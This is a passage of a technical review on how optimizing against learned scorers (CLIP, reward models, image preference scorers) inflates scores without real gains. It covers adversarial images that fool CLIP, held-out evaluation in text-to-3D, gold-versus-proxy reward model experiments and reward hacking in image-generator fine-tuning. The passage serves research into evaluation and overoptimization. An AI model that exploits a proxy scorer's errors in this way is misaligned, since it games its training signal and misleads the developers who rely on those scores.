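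A smaller study, *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite preference when it tested the reduced version of GLIDE that OpenAI released to the public. People rated how well images matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. CLIP guidance averaged 3.3 and classifier-free guidance 2.3, with CLIP guidance scoring higher on ten prompts and tying on two. The team was promoting a rival system and hand-picked the best of five images for each version of GLIDE, which weakens the study. But the result is plausible, because classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the generator has already learned about a caption, and the released model was small and trained on filtered data. CLIP may have supplied information that the model lacked.

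The instructions to raters may also matter. Crowson and colleagues told their raters to rate an ugly image that fits the prompt above an attractive one that doesn't. If GLIDE's raters let realism influence their answers about captions, the caption result would partly reflect photorealism.

### Selection instead of guidance

*GLIDE* also contains evidence about best-of-n selection with CLIP, which *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) had introduced as re-ranking. DALL-E typically generated 512 images per caption, and CLIP's scores determined which to keep. Nichol and colleagues had people compare GLIDE, using classifier-free guidance, with DALL-E, with and without re-ranking. They tested DALL-E at two temperatures, which control how random its sampling is. The figures are GLIDE's win rates, so lower numbers are better for DALL-E.

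| DALL-E's temperature | Re-ranking with CLIP | GLIDE wins, caption match | GLIDE wins, photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No | 83% | 91% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 71% | 89% |
| 0.85 | No | 80% | 84% |
| 0.85 | Yes | 69% | 87% |

People who had no part in the selection judged that re-ranking made DALL-E's images match their captions better. Re-ranking did little for realism, as one would expect from a scorer trained only to match images with text.

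The fall from 83% to 71% is a gain of about 120 Elo points for DALL-E. CLIP guidance gave GLIDE about 135 points over no guidance on the same question. The comparison is rough because the generators were different, but it suggests that both methods brought real gains of similar size. Selection may still be safer. *GLIDE* reports no CLIPScores for the re-ranked images, so there is no direct evidence of how much selection inflated their scores.

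Choosing the highest-scoring image from a batch should, however, inflate the score less than gradient guidance does, because the best score rises slowly with the number of images, and gradient guidance has no such built-in limit. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 32 images is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 512 about 3.0, so sixteen times as many images add less than one standard deviation. "Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation", the DALL-E paper, reports that Inception Score and FID improved with the number of images up to 32, with diminishing returns after that.

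### Were the images adversarial?

Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the metric model. The human ratings are consistent with this, but they could also have a more ordinary explanation. Guidance might, for example, enlarge or repeat the object in the caption, which could raise both CLIP models' scores and look odd to people without any hidden pattern in the pixels.

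Later experiments confirmed that such patterns exist. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) used ViT-B/32, the model behind the original CLIPScore, to score images on a benchmark in which a program must edit a photograph to fit a text. Good edits by a strong program had an average cosine similarity of 0.3031 with the text, compared with 0.2740 for the unedited photographs and 0.2033 for random noise. Ganz and Elad then altered the unedited photographs and the noise to raise their scores, moving each color value by at most 2 levels out of 255, which is too small a change for people to see. The altered photographs scored 0.3547, well above the good edits, and the altered noise scored 0.3037, just above them.

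Ganz and Elad also blended the good edits with random noise that was not optimized to fool CLIP, and CLIP scored moderately noisy versions above the clean ones. A generator could therefore gain a little CLIPScore just by making its images grainier.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many texts. They started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the image's lowest CLIP cosine similarity with any text in a list. For the titles of ten famous paintings, the resulting image looked like noise to a person but had a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 with every title. The real *Mona Lisa* had a similarity of 0.32 with its own title. Another image, made for 25 types of object, outscored 99.92% of real photographs of those objects.

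The image also scored well on texts that Freiberger and colleagues had not used. For 975 other types of object, it outscored 87.3% of the real photographs on average. Testing it only on new prompts would therefore not have shown that its high scores were misleading.

Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap, which means that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate regions. Because of the gap, even a well-matched photograph gets a cosine of only about 0.3, so images unlike any photograph can score much higher. Moving the two regions closer together cut the image's success rate from 99.92% to 3.2%. But a new image optimized against the repaired model outscored 63.2% of the photographs. A repaired scorer can therefore give old exploits low scores and still be a poor target for further optimization.

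Gradient access was not essential either. An evolutionary search using only CLIP's scores reached 97.92% after generating and scoring about 1.4 million candidates. The search applied far more optimization pressure than best-of-512 selection, and each round built on the last.

These attacks had more freedom than CLIP guidance, which must work with a diffusion model that keeps pushing the image toward realism. An experiment from the same month as GLIDE is closer to CLIP guidance. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) used CLIP's gradient to search among the images that a GAN could produce. They started from a dog and tried to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colors. When they averaged the score over many randomly shifted, resized, recolored and partly masked copies of the image, the dog soon became a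 white cat. CLIP's gradient evidently contains useful information about cats, and the averaging made it harder to raise the score without making the picture look like one. Crowson and colleagues averaged over altered copies for a similar reason. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produced recognizable pictures from CLIP without a generator, by optimizing an image at several resolutions together.

For diffusion models, the best evidence concerns image classifiers. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) compared guidance from two classifiers trained on noisy images, one of which they had also trained to resist adversarial attacks. The resistant one improved FID slightly, from 2.97 to 2.85, and people preferred its images. Apparently, training on noisy images, as Nichol and colleagues did with their CLIP model, had not removed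 all the misleading parts of the gradient. Developers still train guidance classifiers this way, for example in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026).

None of this tests whether errors found with the guidance model also fooled the metric model, which is part of the hypothesis. Freiberger and colleagues showed that BLIP and a newer model, SigLIP, are vulnerable too, but they made separate images for each model. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that patterns that exploit one model's quirks often transfer poorly to others. For the same errors to fool both of GLIDE's CLIP models, the two would have had to share some weaknesses. This is plausible because their training data overlap.

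## Text-to-3D: optimizing one CLIP model and testing with another

While OpenAI was testing CLIP guidance on images, other researchers were using CLIP's gradient to build 3D objects from text. They expected the objects to overfit the CLIP model that guided them, so they computed the metric with a different CLIP model. They often published both scores, which show how far an inflated score falls when the evaluator changes. Guidance from image diffusion models has since replaced CLIP guidance in text-to-3D. According to a survey, *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), it produces better shapes and matches complex prompts more closely.

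### How Dream Fields builds an object

The best-known early system comes from Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. It stores an object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small neural network that takes a point in space and returns a color and a density. To draw the object, a program follows a ray through each pixel and adds up the colors along it, giving most weight to the first dense points on the ray. The network starts with random weights, and the optimizer repeats four steps thousands of times:

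1. Choose a random direction from which to view the object.
2. Render an image I from there.
3. Compute the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of I and the caption c.
4. Pass the gradient back through the image to the network's weights, and change them to raise the cosine.

The full loss has a second term:

$$L = -\cos\big(f(I),\, g(c)\big) - \lambda \min(\tau, \bar{T})$$

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\bar{T}$ is the average fraction of light that passes through the scene. The loss rewards transparency up to a target τ of 88%. Without this term, the optimizer produced half-transparent floating patches that got high CLIP scores but that people did not recognize as the object. Objects also tended to come out flat when Jain and colleagues sampled only a narrow range of viewing directions.

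The evaluation measured R-Precision on 153 captions of single objects from MS-COCO, with two safeguards. The retrieval model was different from the model that guided the object's optimization, and the camera was at an elevation of 45° instead of the 30° used during optimization.

### What each safeguard caught

Jain and colleagues optimized a set of objects with each of three models, then scored every set with all three. Two were CLIP checkpoints, B/32 and B/16, which divide an image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. The third, LiT, was trained with the same procedure on a different collection of 3.6 billion captioned images. Brackets mark scores from the model used to optimize the objects.

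| Optimized on | R-Precision, CLIP B/32 | R-Precision, CLIP B/16 | R-Precision, LiT B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| CLIP B/32 | (86.6) | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | (93.5) | 35.6 |
| LiT B/32 | 59.5 | 66.7 | (88.9) |

All generated objects were scored from a 45° angle not used in optimization, yet all three bracketed scores are well above those of real photographs. Testing from a new angle can reveal that an object looks right only from the angles used in optimization, but it evidently does little to detect features that raise a model's score from any angle. When a different model did the scoring, every set of objects scored below the photographs.

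The LiT column suggests that scoring with a second CLIP checkpoint is a lenient test. Photographs score about the same on all three models, but objects made with one CLIP checkpoint score 60 to 74 on the other and only 36 to 43 on LiT. The two CLIP checkpoints were trained on the same images, so they may share errors. LiT also takes higher-resolution images, which may lower the scores of blurry renderings. Jain and colleagues thought the LiT-guided objects had the most detailed shapes and textures, but these scored no better on CLIP B/32 than the B/16-guided ones. They suggested that the CLIP checkpoints' shared training data might explain this.

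Jain and colleagues also ran the optimization up to ten times longer than usual, guided by LiT and scored with CLIP B/32. The training loss kept improving, but R-Precision began to fall after 5,000 to 10,000 iterations. Some of the new details were unrealistic, such as text floating in the scene. This is the pattern of overoptimization, although no one measured whether people also liked the later objects less. They then stopped at 10,000 iterations in most of their quantitative experiments. Because they chose that stopping point partly from B/32 scores, B/32 was not perfectly held out afterward, though the long runs had used other captions.

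The held-out score was also useful for improving the method. A plain NeRF guided by B/16 scored only 31.4 on B/32. Jain and colleagues kept the same CLIP target but added the transparency term, random backgrounds, a better network and a limit on the size of the scene, which together raised the score to 65.4. These additions mostly restricted what the optimizer could build, leaving it fewer ways to raise the score without making a recognizable object.

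### High scores for objects without a recognizable shape

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the NeRF but replaced CLIP with Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model. Their program adds random noise ε to a rendering x, has Imagen predict the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and the caption, and changes the object's weights θ according to the difference:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w(t)\, \big(\hat{\epsilon}(x_t|c) - \epsilon\big)\, \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

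where w(t) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. CLIP plays no part in this, so CLIP R-Precision is a held-out metric for DreamFusion.

For comparison, Poole and colleagues re-implemented Dream Fields with their own version of the NeRF and optimized it on CLIP B/16. They scored every method on two kinds of rendering. The first was the usual color image. The second was textureless, which means that the program paints the whole surface white and lights it, so that only the shape is visible. They added this test because existing metrics often gave high values to a picture painted on a flat surface. These are the scores in *DreamFusion*, again with brackets for the model used in optimization:

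| Evaluator and rendering | Real photographs | Dream Fields, re-implemented | DreamFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16, color | 79.1 | (99.9) | 77.5 |
| CLIP B/32, color | 77.1 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| CLIP L/14, color | – | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| CLIP B/16, shape only | – | (0.8) | 46.6 |
| CLIP B/32, shape only | – | 1.3 | 42.5 |
| CLIP L/14, shape only | – | 1.4 | 58.5 |

Scoring with B/32 instead of B/16 cut the re-implementation's color score by 21 points. The photographs' score also fell by 2 points, so about 19 of the 21 points probably came from fitting B/16 in particular. The re-implementation's B/32 score of 78.6 is 1.5 points above the photographs' score, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of the photographs' score (3.4).

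On shape alone, the same objects scored 1.3 on B/32, compared with 0.7 for picking at random from the 153 captions. The objects scored as well as photographs with a held-out CLIP model, even though it almost never matched their shapes to the right captions.

The Dream Fields re-implementation scored higher than DreamFusion on color and far lower on shape with all three checkpoints. Poole and colleagues write that DreamFusion beat the baselines on color, which is true of the published Dream Fields results but not of their own re-implementation. A developer could have tried several CLIP checkpoints on color images without learning that the shapes were bad. Changing the images given to the evaluator was far more informative here than switching checkpoints.

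However, optimizing CLIP may not be what caused the bad shapes. The conference version, *DreamFusion* (2023), adds results for a basic variant without lighting, varied camera positions or captions adapted to the viewing direction. This variant was also optimized without CLIP, yet it scored 81.5 on B/32 and 84.7 on B/16 in color, higher than either the photographs or the full DreamFusion. Its shape scores were close to zero, and one of its bulldogs had several heads. Color R-Precision seems largely insensitive to shape, so optimizing any target can produce bad shapes without lowering the score. If Poole and colleagues had chosen their final version by this metric, they would have picked the basic variant over the full DreamFusion.

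The shape score also has weaknesses. DreamFusion used textureless renderings during optimization, so they were not a new kind of view for that system. In one case, this led it to carve a pirate hat's skull and crossbones into the surface, and a carved picture could raise the shape score much as a painted one raises the color score. There are also no textureless scores for real objects, and some captions mention colors that a white surface can't show. A score of 42.5 is clearly better than 1.3, but without a reliable reference point it is hard to say whether it is good.

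Later papers adapted the test. *Progressive Text-to-3D Generation for Automatic 3D Prototyping* (2023) computed R-Precision on depth maps, which record only the distance to the surface. *3D-Adapter* (2024) compared textureless renderings with captions ending in "textureless 3D model", so that the captions described what the images showed.

### CLIP-Mesh on three checkpoints

*CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie et al., 2022) used CLIP to deform and paint a sphere with 600 vertices, then repeated the Dream Fields test with the same captions and held-out camera angle. Objects guided by B/16 scored 96.7 on B/16 and 67.8 on B/32. Objects guided by B/32 scored 91.4 on B/32 and 75.8 on B/16. Both sets of objects scored higher than photographs on the model that guided them and lower than photographs on the other model.

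CLIP guidance went wrong on some of the objects. For example, a "mount everest" guided by B/16 had the word "Everest" written on its side and peak. A second CLIP model that recognizes written words would probably match this mountain to its caption too, so evaluating with a different checkpoint is weak protection against this kind of error. Khalid and colleagues found, however, that guidance by B/32 reduced the problem.

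Their results also contain what looks like an accidental leak. In a test of each component, objects guided by B/16 scored 62.7 on B/32 and 70.5 on L/14 before the last component was added. This was a prior, a model that predicts the CLIP embedding of a suitable image from the caption, and the optimizer pulled the renderings toward its prediction. With the prior, the B/32 score rose by 15 points to 77.7, while L/14 rose by 4 and B/16 fell slightly. But Khalid and colleagues had trained the prior on B/32 embeddings, and comparing a rendering with one of those requires B/32's image encoder, so B/32 had probably become a second target. The 4-point rise on L/14 is then the fairer estimate of the improvement, and it is only about as large as the standard error of a score based on 153 objects.

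A different team tested CLIP-Mesh the next year, and this time a change of checkpoint revealed nothing. Tsalicoglou, Manhardt and colleagues (2023), in *TextMesh*, ran three systems on 35 prompts from DreamFusion's public gallery:

| System | CLIP B/32 | CLIP B/16 | CLIP L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Mesh | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| DreamFusion | 94.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| TextMesh | 91.4 | 91.4 | 94.3 |

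Tsalicoglou and colleagues considered CLIP-Mesh's objects the worst of the three and attributed its scores to its direct optimization of CLIP. CLIP-Mesh scored 99.0 even on L/14, which Khalid and colleagues had used only as an evaluator. But the test was easy. All three systems scored near the maximum, and the 8.6-point gap between CLIP-Mesh and TextMesh on B/32 amounts to three prompts. The camera was at 30°, an elevation that CLIP-Mesh's optimization covers. The judgment that CLIP-Mesh's objects were the worst also comes from a rival team, which did not ask outside raters to compare the systems. On the paper's second metric, a version of FID, CLIP-Mesh almost matched the best system (57.5 against 57.4), but this metric is computed from CLIP B/32 embeddings, so it adds little independent evidence.

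One remedy is to guide the object with several CLIP models at once. In *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, Lee and Chang (2022) found that this can prevent the adversarial results that larger CLIP models produce, and that it gives sharper objects. Presumably optimization is less likely to find an error that several models share. However, any model used for guidance can no longer serve as a held-out evaluator.

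### R-Precision for generators that do not optimize CLIP

The evidence against CLIP R-Precision so far comes mostly from generators that optimized CLIP. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (Fei, Parameshwara and colleagues, 2024) tested the metric on twelve systems and variants that used DreamFusion's approach instead. Each produced objects for 100 prompts, and human reviewers marked every object as matching its prompt well or poorly. The paper concludes that R-Precision tracks the human ratings. Its published figures give a correlation of about 0.75, and excluding DreamGaussian, the system reviewers rated lowest, hardly changes it.

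This correlation is decent evidence that R-Precision can roughly rank generators that don't optimize CLIP. It is weaker evidence that R-Precision can show whether a single change to a generator helped. Adding a multi-view diffusion model to DreamGaussian raised the share of objects that people rated as good matches from 15% to 51%, but R-Precision fell from 31 to 22. The correlation also may not hold for generators that do optimize CLIP.

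The correlation also doesn't extend to shape. Text-to-3D systems often give objects extra faces or body parts, a defect called the Janus problem. A face on every side makes every rendering look like a front view, which CLIP matches easily to the caption. *Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) gives an example of a scene with this defect that scored higher than a consistent one.

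Fei and colleagues counted such defects by hand, and across the twelve systems the counts had almost no correlation with R-Precision. ProlificDreamer scored 74.75 with defects in 78 of its 100 objects, while MVDream scored 64.37 with none. Human ratings of prompt match were nearly the same for the two systems, at 72% and 73%. Reviewers judged whether an object captured the prompt, so a defective object, such as a corgi with three ears, could still be rated a match.

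## Gold-versus-proxy experiments

Most of the experiments on images and 3D objects compared a few finished systems. Gao and colleagues tracked whole optimization runs of language models. They used a large reward model in place of human labelers, so they could measure "true" quality at as many points as they liked. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with larger models and adapted it to image generators.

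### A reward model in place of the human

The stand-in for the human was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the team set aside for testing.
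3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels. They were the proxies.
4. The team optimized the language model against one proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. Making the gold model much larger than the proxies reproduces this limitation.

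Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the original language model's answers average 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the original model's average.

### Measuring the distance from the original model

To compare runs, the team needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model π and the original one:

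$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The logarithm is natural, and the average is over the optimized model's outputs. If the two models are identical, the divergence is 0. If every output the optimized model can produce is twice as likely as it was before optimization, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

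For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking all possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random output is equally likely to have any rank u, while the rank of the best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The result does not depend on the scorer, so the formula works for CLIPScore as well as for a reward model.

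The best-of-n divergence formula assumes that no two samples are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model can produce just two outputs, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is. Image generators almost never produce two identical images, so the formula should be close to exact for them.

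### The fitted curves

The gold score R followed a different curve for each method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Each method has its own values of both. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400:

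| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples achieve 79% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 loses only 7% of that maximum. In this example at least, best-of-n overoptimizes very slowly. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted well up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

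For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are also invented values, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails early in training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two. They looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

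Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so for true quality it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Larger proxies and more data

For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. Larger proxies therefore helped mostly by delaying and softening the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized answers fall outside the range of the proxy's training data.

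Training the proxy on more data also raised gold scores, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the proxy almost as inaccurate as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons clearly improved it.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

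### Revisions in 2026

Aouad and colleagues revisited these laws in September 2026 to test how the gains depend on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

They conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

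$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning treats gold scores as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence of K can then buy a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a policy can't do better than pick the best answer it knows something about. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(2M)}$. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

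In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. $\log M$ fit slightly better when the labels were noisy, but the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Under either form, returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

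*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-and-proxy design to judges that give their verdicts as text. "Answer-only" judges name the better of two stories directly, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. The gold judge was an answer-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the one with more votes. It labeled about 22,000 other pairs for the proxy judges. The proxy judges then supplied the preferences used to train story-writing models.

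Thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges trained writers with higher peak gold ratings, although the gap was clearly above zero in only five. Among thinking judges, a version with 79.2% agreement trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how well a scorer works as a training target.

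One run with a thinking judge shows overoptimization clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's Elo rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under its own judge and fell from 803 to 502 under the gold evaluator. These changes imply that its own judge would prefer the step-460 stories to the step-320 stories about 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator only about 15% of the time.

The gold model in this study may be unreliable. It agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels on new human-written stories, but this doesn't show that it was reliable on stories from an optimized model, which can be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only run's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best writers from two settings, that model chose the answer-only writer in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to half to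 confirm the gold model's ranking. The gold model is also an answer-only model from the same family as the proxies, so it may share their biases.

Gao and colleagues' own data contain a small example of the same problem. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer "A sponge" got a gold score of 0.48. Of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. It got a gold score of 0.55, although most people would presumably prefer "A sponge."

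### A composite gold score for images

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, brought the terms "proxy" and "gold" to image generators. They studied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that produces a group of images for each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO is supposed to limit how much a single update can raise an image's probability, but they found that in image generators this limit hardly ever took effect for high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard rescales the updates so that the limit takes effect.

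Each run trained either Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium or Flux.1-dev on one of three targets. The targets were GenEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether an image has the right objects, counts, colors and positions; a text-rendering reward for correctly spelled words in the image; and PickScore. None of the runs in the main comparison had a KL penalty.

The gold score combines three learned scorers, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Wang and colleagues divided each score by the original generator's score and averaged the three results, so the original generator has a gold score of 1.00.

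| Generator | Target | Target score before and after standard training | Gold score, standard training | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Text rendering | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev | GenEval | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
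| Flux.1-dev | Text rendering | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

When the generators trained on GenEval or text rendering, standard training lowered the gold score and visibly degraded the images. Some Flux.1-dev images had horizontal and vertical stripes. GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same target scores as standard training (within 0.01 on GenEval and text rendering) with higher gold scores throughout. Early stopping would not have achieved this, because it would have lowered the target score too.

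By contrast, training on PickScore raised the gold score by 16%, yet Wang and colleagues saw clear reward hacking, with distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The gold score missed both problems. It could not have caught the repeated faces, because each of its scorers scores one image at a time. PickScore and at least two of the three gold scorers were trained on people's choices between images, so they may well share blind spots, such as distorted bodies. *NormGuard* (2026) notes that optimizing PickScore or HPS can itself cause over-sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting.

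The size of the change in the composite is also somewhat arbitrary, so the direction is more informative. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change its preferences. In the PickScore run, ImageReward rose from 1.06 to 1.40, a gain of 32%. If every ImageReward score were one point higher, the gain would be 17%, and the composite would be 1.11 instead of 1.16.

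Wang and colleagues also had people compare 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs, each with one image from standard training and one from GRPO-Guard. The raters clearly preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality and overall, which agrees with the gold score's ranking. But they did not compare either method with the original generator, so their answers can't confirm that standard training made the images worse. The human study also left out the PickScore run, where the gold score and the visible defects disagree.

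### When the gold did not label the proxy's data

On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe the gold score as human-perceived quality, which claims more than the design supports. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model is the standard by construction. The proxy was trained only on the gold model's labels, so any disagreement between them is the proxy's error, and a falling gold score is overoptimization by definition.

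HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward did not label anything for GenEval or PickScore. If the composite falls, the generator may have exploited its target, or it may have genuinely improved at the target task at the expense of other qualities. For example, a generator that learns to draw exactly four clocks when asked may produce plainer pictures, which a scorer that favors attractive pictures will rate lower even though GenEval's scores are correct. If the composite rises, the images may be better, or the target and the gold scorers may share an error. The ambiguity of a fall matters little for the text-rendering and GenEval runs, where the damage was visible, but the ambiguity of a rise matters a great deal for the PickScore run.

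Even when a gold model has labeled the proxy's data, researchers can't tell from the gold model whether those labels matched what people wanted. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiments show how overoptimization develops when the standard is known, but they can't establish that people would consider a particular generator improved.

### An experiment with CLIPScore as the proxy

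The original design doesn't carry over directly to CLIPScore, because CLIP learned from captioned images, not from comparisons labeled by a gold model. A developer could fine-tune CLIP on such comparisons, but the result would be a new preference score. Because CLIP wasn't trained on these comparisons, CLIPScore has no M, so the law of Aouad and colleagues can't be used to calculate a safe divergence for it.

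A more useful experiment would keep CLIPScore unchanged and choose a gold evaluator that also measures whether the image fits the text. The composite from GRPO-Guard would be a poor choice because it also rewards attractiveness and includes HPSv2, a fine-tuned CLIP model. Human raters who judge only the fit to the prompt would be best, and a question-answering judge would be cheaper. The developer would need to check that judge against human ratings on both ordinary and heavily optimized images, since it is most likely to fail on the heavily optimized ones.

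Best-of-n is the easiest place to start because n alone determines the divergence. With 8,192 images for each of 100 prompts, the developer could score every image once with CLIP and once with the judge, then calculate the gold score for every n up to 8,192, or d = 2.8. Scoring all 819,200 images with CLIP would take about three and a half hours at the speed Hessel and colleagues reported. People could not rate that many images, but they could compare just the winners with random images. For instance, 400 comparisons at each of n = 16, 128 and 1,024 would take 1,200 judgments.

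Guidance and fine-tuning can push CLIPScore further than this, so they need their own measurements. Since comparing methods by d is misleading, the developer should plot the gold score against CLIPScore itself and have people compare images from each stage with the original generator's. The developer would also be wise to fix the stages in advance, so that the gold score plays no part in choosing the final checkpoint.

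## Cross-reward tests in fine-tuning and search

Most developers have no gold evaluator, but they can usually get several imperfect scorers. A cross-reward test needs only two. The developer optimizes a generator on scorer A and tracks how its scores on scorer B change, without treating either scorer as ground truth.

1. Choose a base generator, a set of prompts and two scorers, and score the base generator's images with both.
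2. Optimize the generator on A, saving checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. At each checkpoint, generate images from the same prompts and score them with A and B.
4. Plot B against A, so that each checkpoint is a point and the whole run is a curve.
5. Repeat this for every method under comparison, and read off B at the same value of A.

The text-to-3D tables gave mostly end points. A curve of B over training also shows whether B rose at first and when it began to fall. That point is a natural place to stop training, but if B is used to choose it, B is no longer held out.

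### From HPSv2 to PickScore and back

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which fine-tunes a diffusion model by passing the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps. Passing it through only the last step (DRaFT-1) worked better than passing it through all fifty. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again and uses the extra gradients to get a steadier gradient estimate.

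They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways and measured HPSv2 each time:

| Training target and prompts | HPSv2, DRaFT-1 | HPSv2, DRaFT-LV |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2695 | 0.2695 |
| HPSv2, prompts from HPSv2's own dataset | 0.3467 | 0.3536 |
| HPSv2, prompts from Pick-a-Pic | 0.3332 | 0.3349 |
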